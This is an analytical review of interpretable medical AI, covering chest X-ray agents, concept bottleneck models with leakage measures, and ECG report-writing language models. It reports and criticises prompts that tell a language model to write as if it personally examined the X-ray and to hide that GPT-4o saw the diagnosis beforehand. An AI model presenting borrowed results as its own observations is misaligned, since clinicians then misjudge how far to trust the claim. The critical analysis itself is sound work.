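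A change of scanner need not damage the first stage as much as it did in 2018. The two segmentation networks in *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms* were trained on 25,728 slices from one make of scanner and also performed well on another. But a change of patients can do as much harm as a change of scanner. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* describes a network that outlined the choroid, the layer of vessels behind the retina, very accurately in healthy eyes but much less accurately in eyes with macular degeneration.

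The DeepMind system was later evaluated prospectively in Britain. In *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial comparing ordinary referrals with a digital link from optometrists to hospitals. A linked substudy assessed the accuracy of the algorithm's recommendations, according to *Protocol for a qualitative study to explore acceptability, barriers and facilitators*. That design can show how often the software is right, but not whether a clinician who sees the tissue map catches more of its mistakes.

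### A language model that never sees the X-ray

CXReasonAgent, built by Lee and colleagues, returns to written rules and adds conversation. A user asks about a chest X-ray in ordinary language, and a language model answers without access to the image. Its only information about the patient comes from a set of measuring tools.

The language model first matches each question to one of 12 supported tasks. Eight concern anatomy, such as heart size or windpipe position, and four concern film quality. The model then determines whether the user wants a value or a picture. The matching tool outlines the anatomy, takes the measurement by fixed geometric rules and returns the result with the clinical criterion. If the user asked to see the evidence, the tool returns the X-ray with the measurement drawn on it. Finally, the language model writes the answer.

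For heart size, the tool returns the two widths, their ratio and the thresholds for each projection. Lee and colleagues write that the tools also apply the criterion and return the conclusion. However, the sample record in their prompt lists a ratio of 0.50 and both thresholds, but neither the conclusion nor the projection, and at that ratio the diagnosis depends on the projection. If the language model received a record like this, it would have to compare the ratio with the threshold itself, and the guarantee of faithfulness would not cover the diagnosis.

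Lee and colleagues tested the system on CXReasonDial, a set of 1,946 conversations of about eleven turns each, which they built from cases in their earlier benchmark, CXReasonBench. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, wrote the conversations from the tools' measurements and later graded the answers. Lee and colleagues also compared three set-ups of the same model. In the first, it answered directly from the X-ray. In the second, "Tool outputs + LLM", it received all the tools' measurements and answered in a single step. In the third, it ran CXReasonAgent.

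| Set-up with Gemini 3 Flash | Answers that match the tools | Conversations without a failed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the X-ray itself | 43.1% | 8.6% |
| Tool outputs + LLM | 93.2% | 65.8% |
| CXReasonAgent | 99.7% | 90.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from simply having the measurements. Choosing the relevant ones for each question adds 6.5 points, and the benefit accumulates over a long conversation. The comparison with the first row is approximate, because Lee and colleagues exempted models that take the image as input from questions that required a drawing. Two other vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, scored 57.9% and 53.9%. The lower score was for MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine.

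The selection step didn't help every model. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller language model, CXReasonAgent matched the tools more often in single answers (94.7% against 90.3%) but completed fewer conversations without a failure (39.7% against 45.6%).

### What the faithfulness score measures

Lee and colleagues call the middle column of the table "faithfulness", by which they mean agreement between an answer and the tools' output. This agreement doesn't show whether the decision came from the stated measurements. A model could decide on some other basis and still score 100% by reporting the tools' values correctly.

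One of their baselines used no language model. It used hand-made labels to select the right tool output for each question, then inserted that output into fixed sentences. On 100 conversations, this template scored 100% for faithfulness. It lost points only for incomplete answers. For example, when a user asked whether the film was good enough to interpret, it gave four separate quality checks but no overall verdict.

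The score also can't reveal the tools' mistakes, because the reference answers come from the same tools. Suppose the software traces the heart too wide and gets a ratio of 0.56 when the true value is 0.48. The reference answer will be 0.56 and "enlarged". CXReasonAgent will repeat it and get full marks, while a vision-language model that correctly answers 0.48 will be marked as hallucinating. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from differences in measurement rather than hallucination, though probably not much, because the gap is so large.

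Lee and colleagues say that they shared the source on purpose, to test whether the agent picks the right evidence and communicates it correctly. The design is reasonable for that purpose. A separate manual review of the tools' output supported the extracted measurements in 1,198 of 1,200 cases. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent may pass on a tool's error and that they have not established whether it could detect one. The language model has no access to the image, so it could detect only errors that make the numbers implausible.

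The choice of grader adds a smaller uncertainty. On the same 100 conversations by the version built on Qwen3-8B, GPT-6 Astra scored faithfulness at 91.7% and Gemini 3 Flash scored it at 97.5%. For the two larger models, the graders' scores were within half a percentage point of each other.

### A model that can overrule the measurement

In X-Ragent, the system of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the language model sees the X-ray as well as the measurements and gives the final answer itself. Wang and colleagues want the model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, to weigh the two against each other rather than trust the tools blindly. It might notice that an outline wrongly extends into the lung, which CXReasonAgent's language model cannot do because it doesn't see the X-ray. But the clinician can then no longer tell from a correct ratio on the screen where the answer came from.

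The model first processes the film and determines whether to request more information, such as an enlarged view of one region or a description of how a disease usually appears. Separate software measures the cardiothoracic ratio, the difference in area between the lungs, and any sideways shift of the structures in the middle of the chest. The model receives these values only if a validity check confirms that the film was taken from back to front and that the outlines of the anatomy are usable.

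On ChestAgentBench, a test of 2,500 multiple-choice questions, the check withheld the measurements for 31% of inputs. In one case the cardiothoracic ratio would have been 1.79, meaning a heart almost twice as wide as the chest. In another, the software calculated that the right lung was about a third the size of the left. When Wang and colleagues ran that case with and without the invalid value, the model chose a wrong answer with it and the right answer without it. This small intervention experiment shows that a measurement can change X-Ragent's decision, at least in one case and for the worse.

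The check made little difference across the whole test. Accuracy was 71.68% with the part of the check that examines the view and 71.44% without it. The improvement came from 613 films that were not frontal or were otherwise unusual, where the check corrected nine answers and made three correct answers wrong. If the check had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. Sixteen answers also changed on ordinary frontal films, eight in each direction, although the check should have let those measurements through, so some of the changes are probably noise. These figures support a validity check less strongly than the common-sense argument that a system shouldn't rely on an impossible measurement, such as a heart wider than the chest.

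Wang and colleagues also train the model to respect the measurements. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question and training favours those with the highest reward. With their chosen weights, the reward is

R = F + A × (1 + 0.5 C − 0.05 T).

F is 0 for a properly formatted answer and −1 otherwise. A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. C is the share of the relevant, valid measurements that the model's written reasoning interprets correctly, and T is the number of times the model asks for optional help. A correct answer earns 1.5 if the model interprets the ratio correctly and uses no help, and 1 if it misreads the ratio. A wrong answer earns 0 even if the model interprets the ratio correctly.

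This reward encourages agreement between the text and the measurements, but it doesn't require the answer to depend on them. A model that recognises an enlarged heart from the image and then writes "the ratio of 0.56 confirms enlargement" earns the full 1.5. Adding the consistency term to a reward for correctness and format raised accuracy on ChestAgentBench from 69.4% to 70.6%. Adding the penalty for optional help as well raised it to 71.7%, but only when both terms applied solely to correct answers. These accuracy figures don't show how often the model overruled a measurement, or whether it was right to do so.

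The most relevant ablation removed the measurements from the finished system, which lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 70.8%. The model evidently reaches most of its answers without them. But many of the questions have nothing to do with heart size or lung area, and the check had already withheld the values for almost a third of the films, so the model may rely on the measurements more when they are relevant. Testing this would require changing the ratio on questions about heart size and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

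### What a recomputed answer leaves unchecked

Even in the strictest design, the calculation begins with a neural network that finds the anatomy. Lee and colleagues describe their measurements as deterministic, which means that the same film always gives the same values, even when the network has misplaced an outline. The reviewer can see where the network drew the border of the heart but not why, so can't predict which patients it will fail on.

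Reviewers also need to see the original image beside the segmentation. *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* describes how an imaging artefact can make a retinal vessel appear to stop abruptly, which looks like a small lesion in the segmentation. A reviewer who checks only the segmentation could confirm a lesion that isn't there.

The criterion also goes unchecked. Like the studies that Belde and colleagues reviewed, the two chest X-ray systems define the cardiothoracic ratio in different ways. CXReasonAgent divides the width of the heart by the greatest width of the lungs anywhere below the top of the heart. X-Ragent divides it by the width of the lungs at the level where the heart is widest, so its ratio is always at least as large when both systems use the same outlines. If the heart is 240 pixels wide and the lungs are 500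 pixels at their widest but 470 at the level where the heart is widest, CXReasonAgent gets 0.48 and X-Ragent gets 0.51. The first ratio indicates a normal heart and the second an enlarged one, yet a reviewer who repeats either calculation will find no mistake. For films taken from front to back, CXReasonAgent raises the cut-off, while X-Ragent's rules prevent it from giving the ratio.

The last unchecked part is the wording. CXReasonAgent's prompt tells the language model to write "as if you personally reviewed the chest X-ray image" and not to mention that the information came from elsewhere. Users therefore read "I count 9 right posterior ribs" when the count came from segmentation software, not the language model. The number may be right, but the sentence misinforms clinicians about its source, which they would want to know when deciding how far to trust it.

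The language model can also depart from the tools' output. In one conversation, Gemini 3 Flash requested a picture when the user had asked for a value, then made up numbers and units that appeared in neither the tool's output nor the earlier conversation. In another, Qwen3-8B identified the evidence it received as being about the heart instead of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, but still gave unsupported thresholds and interpretations. Lee and colleagues note that their system has no dedicated mechanism to check that the evidence is sufficient before the model answers. Printing the tool's own record beside the text would at least let a clinician see when the two differ.

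## Models that decide through a learned layer of clinical concepts

A fixed rule works for heart size because radiologists have a ratio and a cut-off to apply. To grade knee arthritis, a radiologist weighs bone spurs, joint narrowing and other signs against each other, and there is no simple formula for doing this. A concept bottleneck model learns from examples how to weigh the signs, but it still computes the grade from those named signs alone.

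### Two functions in a row

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave an older idea this name and a general recipe. The model consists of two functions:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Here x is the image, ĉ is a list of predicted concepts such as "bone spur, inner side", and ŷ is the predicted diagnosis or grade. The hats distinguish predictions from the values people recorded, c and y. The function f never receives the image. The retinal system of De Fauw and colleagues has the same structure but uses a tissue map instead of named concepts.

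Developers can train the two functions in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the recorded concepts from images, while f learns to predict the diagnosis from the recorded concepts, and the two meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising a single loss over all training images i and concepts j:

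Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

L_Y penalises a wrong diagnosis, L_C penalises a wrong concept, and λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the diagnosis. With λ at zero, the model is an ordinary end-to-end network with a narrow layer in the middle. A very large λ makes joint training resemble sequential training. Unlike sequential training, joint training lets errors in the diagnosis change how the model computes its concepts.

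### Grading arthritic knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The model predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard X-ray measure of osteoarthritis severity, which the researchers compressed to a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts covered bone spurs, sclerosis (abnormally dense bone) and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists had graded each sign separately on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and had also graded spurs and sclerosis separately on the thigh bone and shin bone. Koh and colleagues left out eight rarer findings, such as cysts, because too few X-rays showed them for the network to learn them.

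The root-mean-square error, roughly the typical size of a miss in grades, was 0.418 for the joint and sequential models, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for a standard end-to-end network. Restricting the decision to ten clinical signs therefore did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model also matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data.

Another model in the paper used a shared network to predict the concepts and the grade in parallel. Its error was 0.425, but it did not use the predicted concepts to compute the grade, so editing "bone spur" would have left the grade unchanged.

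The bottleneck models use edited concepts to compute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on separate data. Replacing two of the ten reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone, but say that careful studies with people would be needed to show this.

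Some of the improvement from the simulated corrections may come from the way the concepts were recorded. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded signs other than joint narrowing only for patients who had reached grade 2 on the original scale in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. A recorded bone spur therefore also indicates that the patient had arthritis in a knee at some point, which a radiologist might not be able to tell from the current film.

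Koh and colleagues trained one joint model with λ at 0.01, which gave the concepts very little weight compared with the grade. The model did slightly worse when it was given the correct concept values. If its "bone spur" value had represented only bone spurs, the correct value should have helped, so it probably encoded other information too.

### How a score comes to carry more than its name

The usual explanation is leakage. Suppose a joint model for chest X-rays has a "heart enlarged" concept and must decide which patients need urgent review. Two patients have enlarged hearts, and the model gives one a score of 0.71 and the other 0.93. It flags anyone above 0.8, so it flags only the second patient.

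Suppose that the gap between the scores comes from the scanner. The second patient was too ill to leave bed, so a technician took the film with a portable machine. It could develop like this:

1. People recorded the concept as yes or no, but the model's score can take any value between 0 and 1.
2. Any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", so 0.71 and 0.93 are both correct, and the model's concept accuracy is the same whichever it gives.
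3. Patients filmed in bed are sicker on average, so the model predicts urgency better if it can tell which films came from a portable machine.
4. Joint training therefore pushes the scores of enlarged hearts on bedside films upwards, and the decision stage learns to cut at 0.8.

A clinician who checks both films will agree each time that the heart is enlarged and find nothing wrong. They may take 0.93 to mean a larger heart or a more certain finding, but in this example it means neither. The model would also treat the same patient differently if they were moved from a bed to the X-ray room.

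Corrections can also go wrong. Suppose the clinician measures the first patient's heart, confirms that it is enlarged and sets the score to 1. The score is now above 0.8, so the model flags the patient for urgent review, even though the clinician only confirmed the model's original finding.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the decision solves this problem. Both patients get a 1, so the decision stage treats them the same, and confirming the finding changes nothing. But rounding also discards information that a clinician would want the model to use. A score of 0.51 becomes the same as 0.99, so the decision stage can't take into account which findings are doubtful, and a tiny change near 0.5 can reverse the diagnosis. If the score partly reflected how enlarged the heart was, rounding removes that information too. And if patients X-rayed in bed do need review more often, the model becomes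 less accurate unless it has another concept that captures how ill they are.

Some leakage can survive rounding. For example, the larger heart shadow on a bedside film could push a normal heart's score from 0.45 to 0.55, which rounds to a mistaken "yes". That mistake still indicates that the film probably came from a bedside machine. A decision stage can learn to use such mistakes if it is trained on the model's own predictions, but not if it is trained on the recorded concepts, which don't contain them.

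This may explain a disagreement in the literature. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) as showing that yes/no concepts still leak, though less than continuous scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write that yes/no models have no leakage by definition, but they apply the term only to models with independent training.

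### One concept that did the work of ten

An early demonstration of leakage used the same knee X-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reduced the bottleneck to a single concept and trained a separate model for each of the ten concepts. They compared each model with a predictor that received only the recorded value of the same concept. If a model's score contained only information about the concept, the model should have done no better than that predictor.

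| What the decision stage receives | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Recorded values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

For one of the concepts, predicting the grade from the recorded value gave an error of 0.80, while predicting it from the joint model's score gave 0.44, about the same as the standard end-to-end network of Koh and colleagues. The score was labelled as one sign of arthritis but contained most of the network's information about the grade, and a radiologist who corrected the score would have overwritten all of that information.

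The sequential models also did slightly better than the recorded values for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09. Their concept stage was not trained to predict the grade, so the continuous scores presumably carried the extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as its users expect.

With all ten recorded values, the error falls to 0.16 (right-hand column), so most of the error comes from misreading the film rather than from combining the signs badly. This helps clinicians who want to check such models, because they can look for misread signs.

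Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to see which parts of the image each concept came from, in a model that identifies birds. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. This is weaker evidence than the knee result, and they acknowledge that existing heat-map methods may not be suited to the task.

### Putting a number on leakage

A developer can't detect leakage from accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of simple shapes, and both identified every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model stayed perfect and the other lost 67 percentage points of accuracy. The second model had relied on details in its predicted concept scores that the true values didn't contain.

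To measure this directly, they use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing anything, in bits. The mutual information I(a, y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once a is known. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y) ] / H(y) ).

It compares how informative the model's score for a concept is about the answer with how informative the true concept is. The result is 0 if the score is no more informative than the true concept, and can approach 1 if the true concept is uninformative about the answer but the score predicts it almost perfectly.

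In the chest X-ray example, suppose half of all patients have enlarged hearts, half of those were X-rayed in bed, and all patients with both features, and no others, need urgent review. A quarter of patients are then urgent, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the heart is enlarged reduces this by 0.31 bits. The model's score also separates bedside films from the rest, so knowing the score removes all 0.81 bits. The leakage score is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, which means about 62% of the information the model's score gives about urgency doesn't come from heart size.

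Parisini and colleagues compared this leakage measure with the accuracy that models lost when given the true concepts. They used eight settings: six synthetic, one with bird photographs, and one with HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 visual concepts. In all eight, models with more leakage tended to lose more accuracy, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. The correlation was lowest for the skin lesions, the only medical images. For those images, an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, had essentially no correlation with the loss (−0.06).

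Leakage grew when training put too little weight on the concepts, when the scores could take many more values than the recorded concepts, and when the decision stage was too simple for the task. Putting more weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never eliminated it in models with continuous scores.

Missing concepts also caused leakage. On the skin lesions, a decision stage trained on the true concepts was 99.9% accurate with the full set and 84.0% accurate after Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of them. Across their datasets, 14 of 15 types of model leaked more when concepts were missing. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records, so the model may encode clues about spread in its "tumour grade" score. A clinician who corrects the grade would then change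 the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage slightly differently, as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the scores add about the answer once the true concepts are known. In the chest example this is 0.5 bits, the same as the difference above. The two definitions can disagree when a score is both inaccurate and leaky. A score that often gets heart size wrong but encodes the scanner could be exactly as informative about the answer as the true concept. Its CTL would then be zero, but the conditional measure would still be above zero because of the scanner information. Makonnen and colleagues validated their measure mainly on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the leakage, but some were negative, which is impossible for true leakage and reflects estimation error.

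Both measures depend on the recorded concepts being right. If the people who labelled the training X-rays often missed enlarged hearts, the labels will carry less information than the true concept, and a model that reads hearts correctly will appear to leak. Both measures also treat severity as leakage if the labels are only yes or no, since a score that rises with the size of the heart carries more information than a yes or no. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the datasets behind 123 papers on these models. It lists noisy, missing and subjective concept labels in CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, and missing labels in the knee data. Bird photographs appeared in 72 of the papers and the knee X-rays in six, so most of what researchers know about concept bottlenecks comes from work on bird photographs.

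Developers can also train models to reduce leakage. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues turn the CTL into a penalty that the model minimises along with its other errors. They developed this method on news articles with photographs, so whether it helps with medical images is still unknown.

### The case for letting some information through

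*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are almost never complete, because labelling every image with every relevant sign is expensive and nobody knows in advance which signs will matter. If an image contains useful information that the listed concepts lack, a model restricted to those concepts can't use it and will be less accurate. People rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for a better explanation. A practical model therefore needs some way to use the missing information, which counts as leakage under the definitions above.

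The paper calls leakage benign if the model's internal values retain the useful information that the concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept sits in a separate part that a user can overwrite without destroying the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers given after every named concept is set to its true value. The model then has to learn to respond to corrections while keeping the additional information outside the parts that are overwritten.

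The main demonstration uses bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with independent training identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%. It recognised the concepts about equally well and improved when given the true ones. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, versus 4.5 for two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the new penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

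These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents corrections from working. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it sometimes does, and shows several leaky models that hardly respond to corrections when concepts are missing. The paper also accepts that shortcuts, such as a model relying on the type of scanner, are a legitimate concern, and doesn't try to disprove this because it holds that shortcuts affect all neural networks.

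The most important concession for checking is that a user who inspects a leaky model's concepts can no longer fully reconstruct its reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. But this treats two different problems as one. A model that decides only from yes/no concepts may give a wrong answer because a sign is missing from its list, yet its answer still follows from the concepts on the screen, and a clinician who knows about the missing sign can allow for it. In the leaky model, the information behind the 26-point gain in accuracy is unnamed, so the clinician can't check it against the film. The similar weights show that the named concepts matter in similar ways, but not how much the 500 unnamed values contribute.

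Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite practical conclusion. They advise developers to first train a decision stage on the true concepts. If even a complex decision stage is not accurate enough and no further concepts are available, they would consider the task unsuitable for this kind of model with the data at hand.

Which advice is better depends on what the concepts are for. A clinic that mainly wants accurate predictions it can correct has good reason to prefer the leaky bird model's design. But if a clinic relies on someone checking the concepts as its safeguard, that design leaves part of the decision unchecked. A compromise is to keep the unnamed values in a separate channel. If the decision stage is a simple weighted sum, as in the bird model, software could show how much of each prediction came from that channel, and the clinician could be more cautious when the share is large.

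### Showing where a concept comes from

Even without leakage, a model could report a concept correctly for the wrong reason. It might report "streaks" on a skin lesion because of a ruler beside it. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to expose such errors in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* by marking where in the image each concept comes from, without needing people to outline the findings in advance.

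Their method uses a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images of the same kind. An encoder converts the patient's image into a code from which the generator can redraw it, and the model predicts the concepts from this code. To locate "streaks", the software changes the code in the direction that raises or lowers the streaks score, redraws the image and records which pixels changed most. It repeats this with changes of different sizes and keeps the pixels that stand out in at least five of the resulting maps. Fang and colleagues explain that a single change would be unreliable, because a large one also alters related features and a small one may not visibly alter the picture.

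The method was tested on 3,611 skin images with seven melanoma-related concepts, and on CheXpert's 224,316 chest X-rays with 14 abnormalities. The final decision follows a fixed rule in which two or more concepts mean melanoma and one or more abnormalities make a chest X-ray abnormal. A clinician can easily repeat that count, so checking should focus on the concepts.

The model's concepts were often wrong. Fang and colleagues report its average F1 score, which combines the share of real findings that the model detected with the share of its detections that were real. The score was 63% on the skin images, equal to that of a method trained on human outlines, and 39% on the chest X-rays, equal to that of an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Showing the location of each concept did not make the concepts more accurate than those of the best existing methods.

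The evidence that the marks are in the right places is weaker. Fang and colleagues show example images in which their marks look tighter and more specific than those of other methods, but readers can only judge from these whether the marks are plausible. They give no score for localisation, although their skin dataset included human outlines to compare with. The marks also come from comparing one redrawn image with another, so if the encoder fails to reproduce a faint streak, the streak can't appear in the comparison.

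### A guarantee about what the score can depend on

Parveen and Zia's lung-nodule model typically excludes about two-thirds of the patches in a scan. For a fixed pattern of exclusions, the excluded patches are guaranteed not to affect the model's score.

To make the guarantee exact, Parveen and Zia had to find every route by which a patch could influence the result. They used Mamba, a type of network that reads the patches in sequence and has an internal "step size" controlling how strongly each one updates its memory. They found that setting a patch's step size to zero, which developers often assume removes its influence, was neither necessary nor sufficient, because an earlier operation had already mixed each patch with its neighbours. When they left that operation unblocked, noise in the excluded patches moved the malignancy score by as much as 5.0 on the logit scale, enough to change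 a probability from 8% to 92%. The guarantee became exact when they blocked excluded patches before the mixing and ignored them in the final readout.

The guarantee restricts which parts of the film leaked information can come from, which would help with some of the problems in the chest X-ray example. If a portable machine prints a label in the corner of its films and the model excludes that corner, the label's contents can't reach the score through that corner. But a portable machine may also change the texture of the whole film, including the patches the model uses. The guarantee doesn't limit what a concept score can encode from those patches, so information can still leak through them.

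It is important that the pattern of excluded patches stays fixed, because the model chooses that pattern based on the image. Using an earlier version of the model, Parveen and Zia replaced the excluded patches with air and let the model choose again. This time it included all of them, and the concept scores changed. So an excluded patch can still affect the result by changing which patches the model excludes.

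Parveen and Zia used 764 nodules from 348 patients in LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans in which radiologists rated each nodule. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model ranks a random malignant nodule above a random benign one. The AUROC was 0.843 both with and without the exclusions, so the guarantee did not reduce accuracy, although only the version with exclusions was trained with radiologists' outlines. The best end-to-end network scored 0.908.

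The average rank correlation between the model's predicted concepts and the radiologists' ratings was only 0.40, against 0.51 for bottleneck models built on two other kinds of network, so a radiologist who checks the model's rating for "spikiness" will often disagree with it. Replacing the predicted concepts with the radiologists' ratings, one at a time in random order, raised the average AUROC to 0.893 after five replacements, but it fell to 0.890 after the sixth. The improvement was steady in only 7 of the 15 copies of the model. In one of the five groups of test patients, the model did better with its own concepts than with the radiologists' ratings, for example 0.876 against 0.856.

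Leakage would produce that reversal, but so could an unusual set of ratings in the group, and Parveen and Zia leave the cause open. They found no sign that the concepts carried more information about each other than the radiologists' ratings did, but this doesn't test whether the concepts carry hidden information about malignancy. The malignancy labels were also radiologists' ratings rather than biopsy results, and they often came from the same radiologists who had rated the concepts. This may make corrections look more helpful than they would if judged against the true diagnosis. Parveen and Zia list further limits, including a single dataset, one slice per nodule and no test at another hospital, and warn that readers could mistake the certified region for a clinically validated explanation.

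## Language models that write measurements into their reports

A concept bottleneck model has to compute its decision from its concept scores, even if those scores carry extra information. A language model that writes a report receives the whole recording and writes the measurements and the diagnosis in the same text, so its diagnosis need not depend on the measurements.

### How a model learns to write "QRS 142 ms"

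Suppose a model writes "QRS 142 ms, consistent with left bundle branch block". In left bundle branch block, the electrical signal reaches the left ventricle late, which stretches the QRS complex beyond 120 ms. To write this, the model first uses an encoder network to turn the ECG recording into lists of numbers. The language model then combines these with the user's question and writes the report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token can depend on the recording, the question and everything written so far.

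Training uses recordings paired with finished reports, and it adjusts the model to make those reports more probable. It minimises

L = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where x is the encoded recording and question, and yⱼ is the j-th token of the reference report.

The diagnosis may depend on the number, since the number is among the earlier tokens, but the loss doesn't require it. Software computed the 142 ms from the same recording that the model receives. Given the full recording, the number therefore adds no information:

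P(diagnosis | recording, 142 ms) = P(diagnosis | recording).

A model that recognises the block from the shape of the waves and ignores the number it wrote can do as well on this loss as one that uses the number. Nothing in the training reports distinguishes the two, because they never pair the same recording with a different number and a different diagnosis. The model may still depend on the number, since writing down an intermediate result can help a network that can't do the whole calculation at once. Testing this requires changing the number and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

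The QRS of 142 ms in this example could not have established left bundle branch block on its own, because it fits right bundle branch block just as well. Clinicians tell the two apart by the shape of the complex, particularly in the chest lead V1. A printed number also can't influence a diagnosis that comes before it, as in "left bundle branch block is present, as shown by a QRS of 142 ms", although the network may have estimated the duration internally.

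The loss is also poorly suited to teaching measurement, because it doesn't depend on how far the wrong values are from the correct one. Suppose two models each give the correct value, 142, a probability of 5%. One spreads the remaining 95% over values between 136 and 148, the other over values between 80 and 200. Both get the same penalty for this number, though the first is much closer to measuring the QRS.

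### Explanations written from the answer

GEM (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is an influential model of this kind. It has two encoders, one for the voltage signal and one for an image of the same ECG. Small connecting networks convert the encoders' outputs into the form that the language model uses for words. Training adjusts the connecting networks and the language model but not the encoders.

The training reports come from a separate process:

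1. FeatureDB, a measuring program with no trainable parts, records 14 features of each heartbeat in each of the twelve leads, including the heart rate, the PR interval, the QRS duration and the QTc.
2. A prompt gives these measurements and the recording's existing report to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.
3. GPT-4o writes an explanation of up to 300 words that cites the measurements and arrives at the diagnosis in the report.

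Lan and colleagues produced about 30,000 explanations this way from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a large hospital collection, and added 1.16 million conversations from an earlier project.

The prompt tells GPT-4o to trust the report if the measurements show an abnormality that the report doesn't mention. It also tells GPT-4o to hide that it has seen the report, and to treat the machine measurements "as if you had computed them yourself". The resulting text describes someone measuring an ECG and working towards a diagnosis, although a program did the measuring and GPT-4o had the diagnosis from the start.

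When GEM reads a new ECG, it receives the signal, the image and the question, but not FeatureDB's measurements, so any interval it prints is the language model's own estimate. Its reports still often begin by referring to "computed measurements", a phrase it presumably learned from the training text.

*MEETI* applies the same method to nearly the whole hospital collection, about 785,000 recordings, and in one of its examples the explanation contradicts the measurements. The diagnosis in the existing report is atrial fibrillation, a rhythm without P waves, but FeatureDB still recorded a P wave lasting 94 ms and a PR interval of 102 ms. GPT-4o's explanation cites the absence of distinct P waves. The explanation is probably right and the measurements wrong, but GPT-4o must have taken the missing P waves from the diagnosis, or from something else that contradicted the measurements. Other recordings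 probably have the same problem, since *MEETI* lists essentially no missing PR intervals in the entire collection, and many hospital patients have atrial fibrillation.

The explanations also appear to contain a systematic error in units. *MEETI* gives the RR interval without a unit, but the values must be counts of samples. The median interval is 400, and the median heart rate is 74.5 beats per minute. An interval of 400 ms would give a rate of 60,000 / 400 = 150 beats per minute. The ECGs have 500 samples per second, so 400 samples last 800 ms, which gives a rate of 75.

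GPT-4o seems to have read the sample counts as milliseconds. One of GEM's training explanations cites a short RR interval of "255 ms" and a pause of "517 ms". GEM repeats the mistake in a case published in *ECG-R1*, where it gives a heart rate of 68 beats per minute and early beats after 238 and 241 ms. An interval of 238 ms would mean a momentary rate of 252 beats per minute, whereas 238 samples would mean 126, which is far more typical of an early beat. A clinician checking the interval against the paper grid would notice that the reported value is half the true length, but the sentence itself reads normally.

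On 2,381 recordings kept out of training, GEM's diagnosis accuracy was 86%, compared with 76% for PULSE, an earlier language model for ECG images. GEM scored about 75 out of 100 for citing ECG features, compared with 50 for PULSE. GPT-4o graded both. On conventional tests of diagnosis, the version of GEM built on a language model with no previous ECG training beat PULSE on two of five datasets, by 7.4 and 3.6 points, and did slightly worse on the other three.

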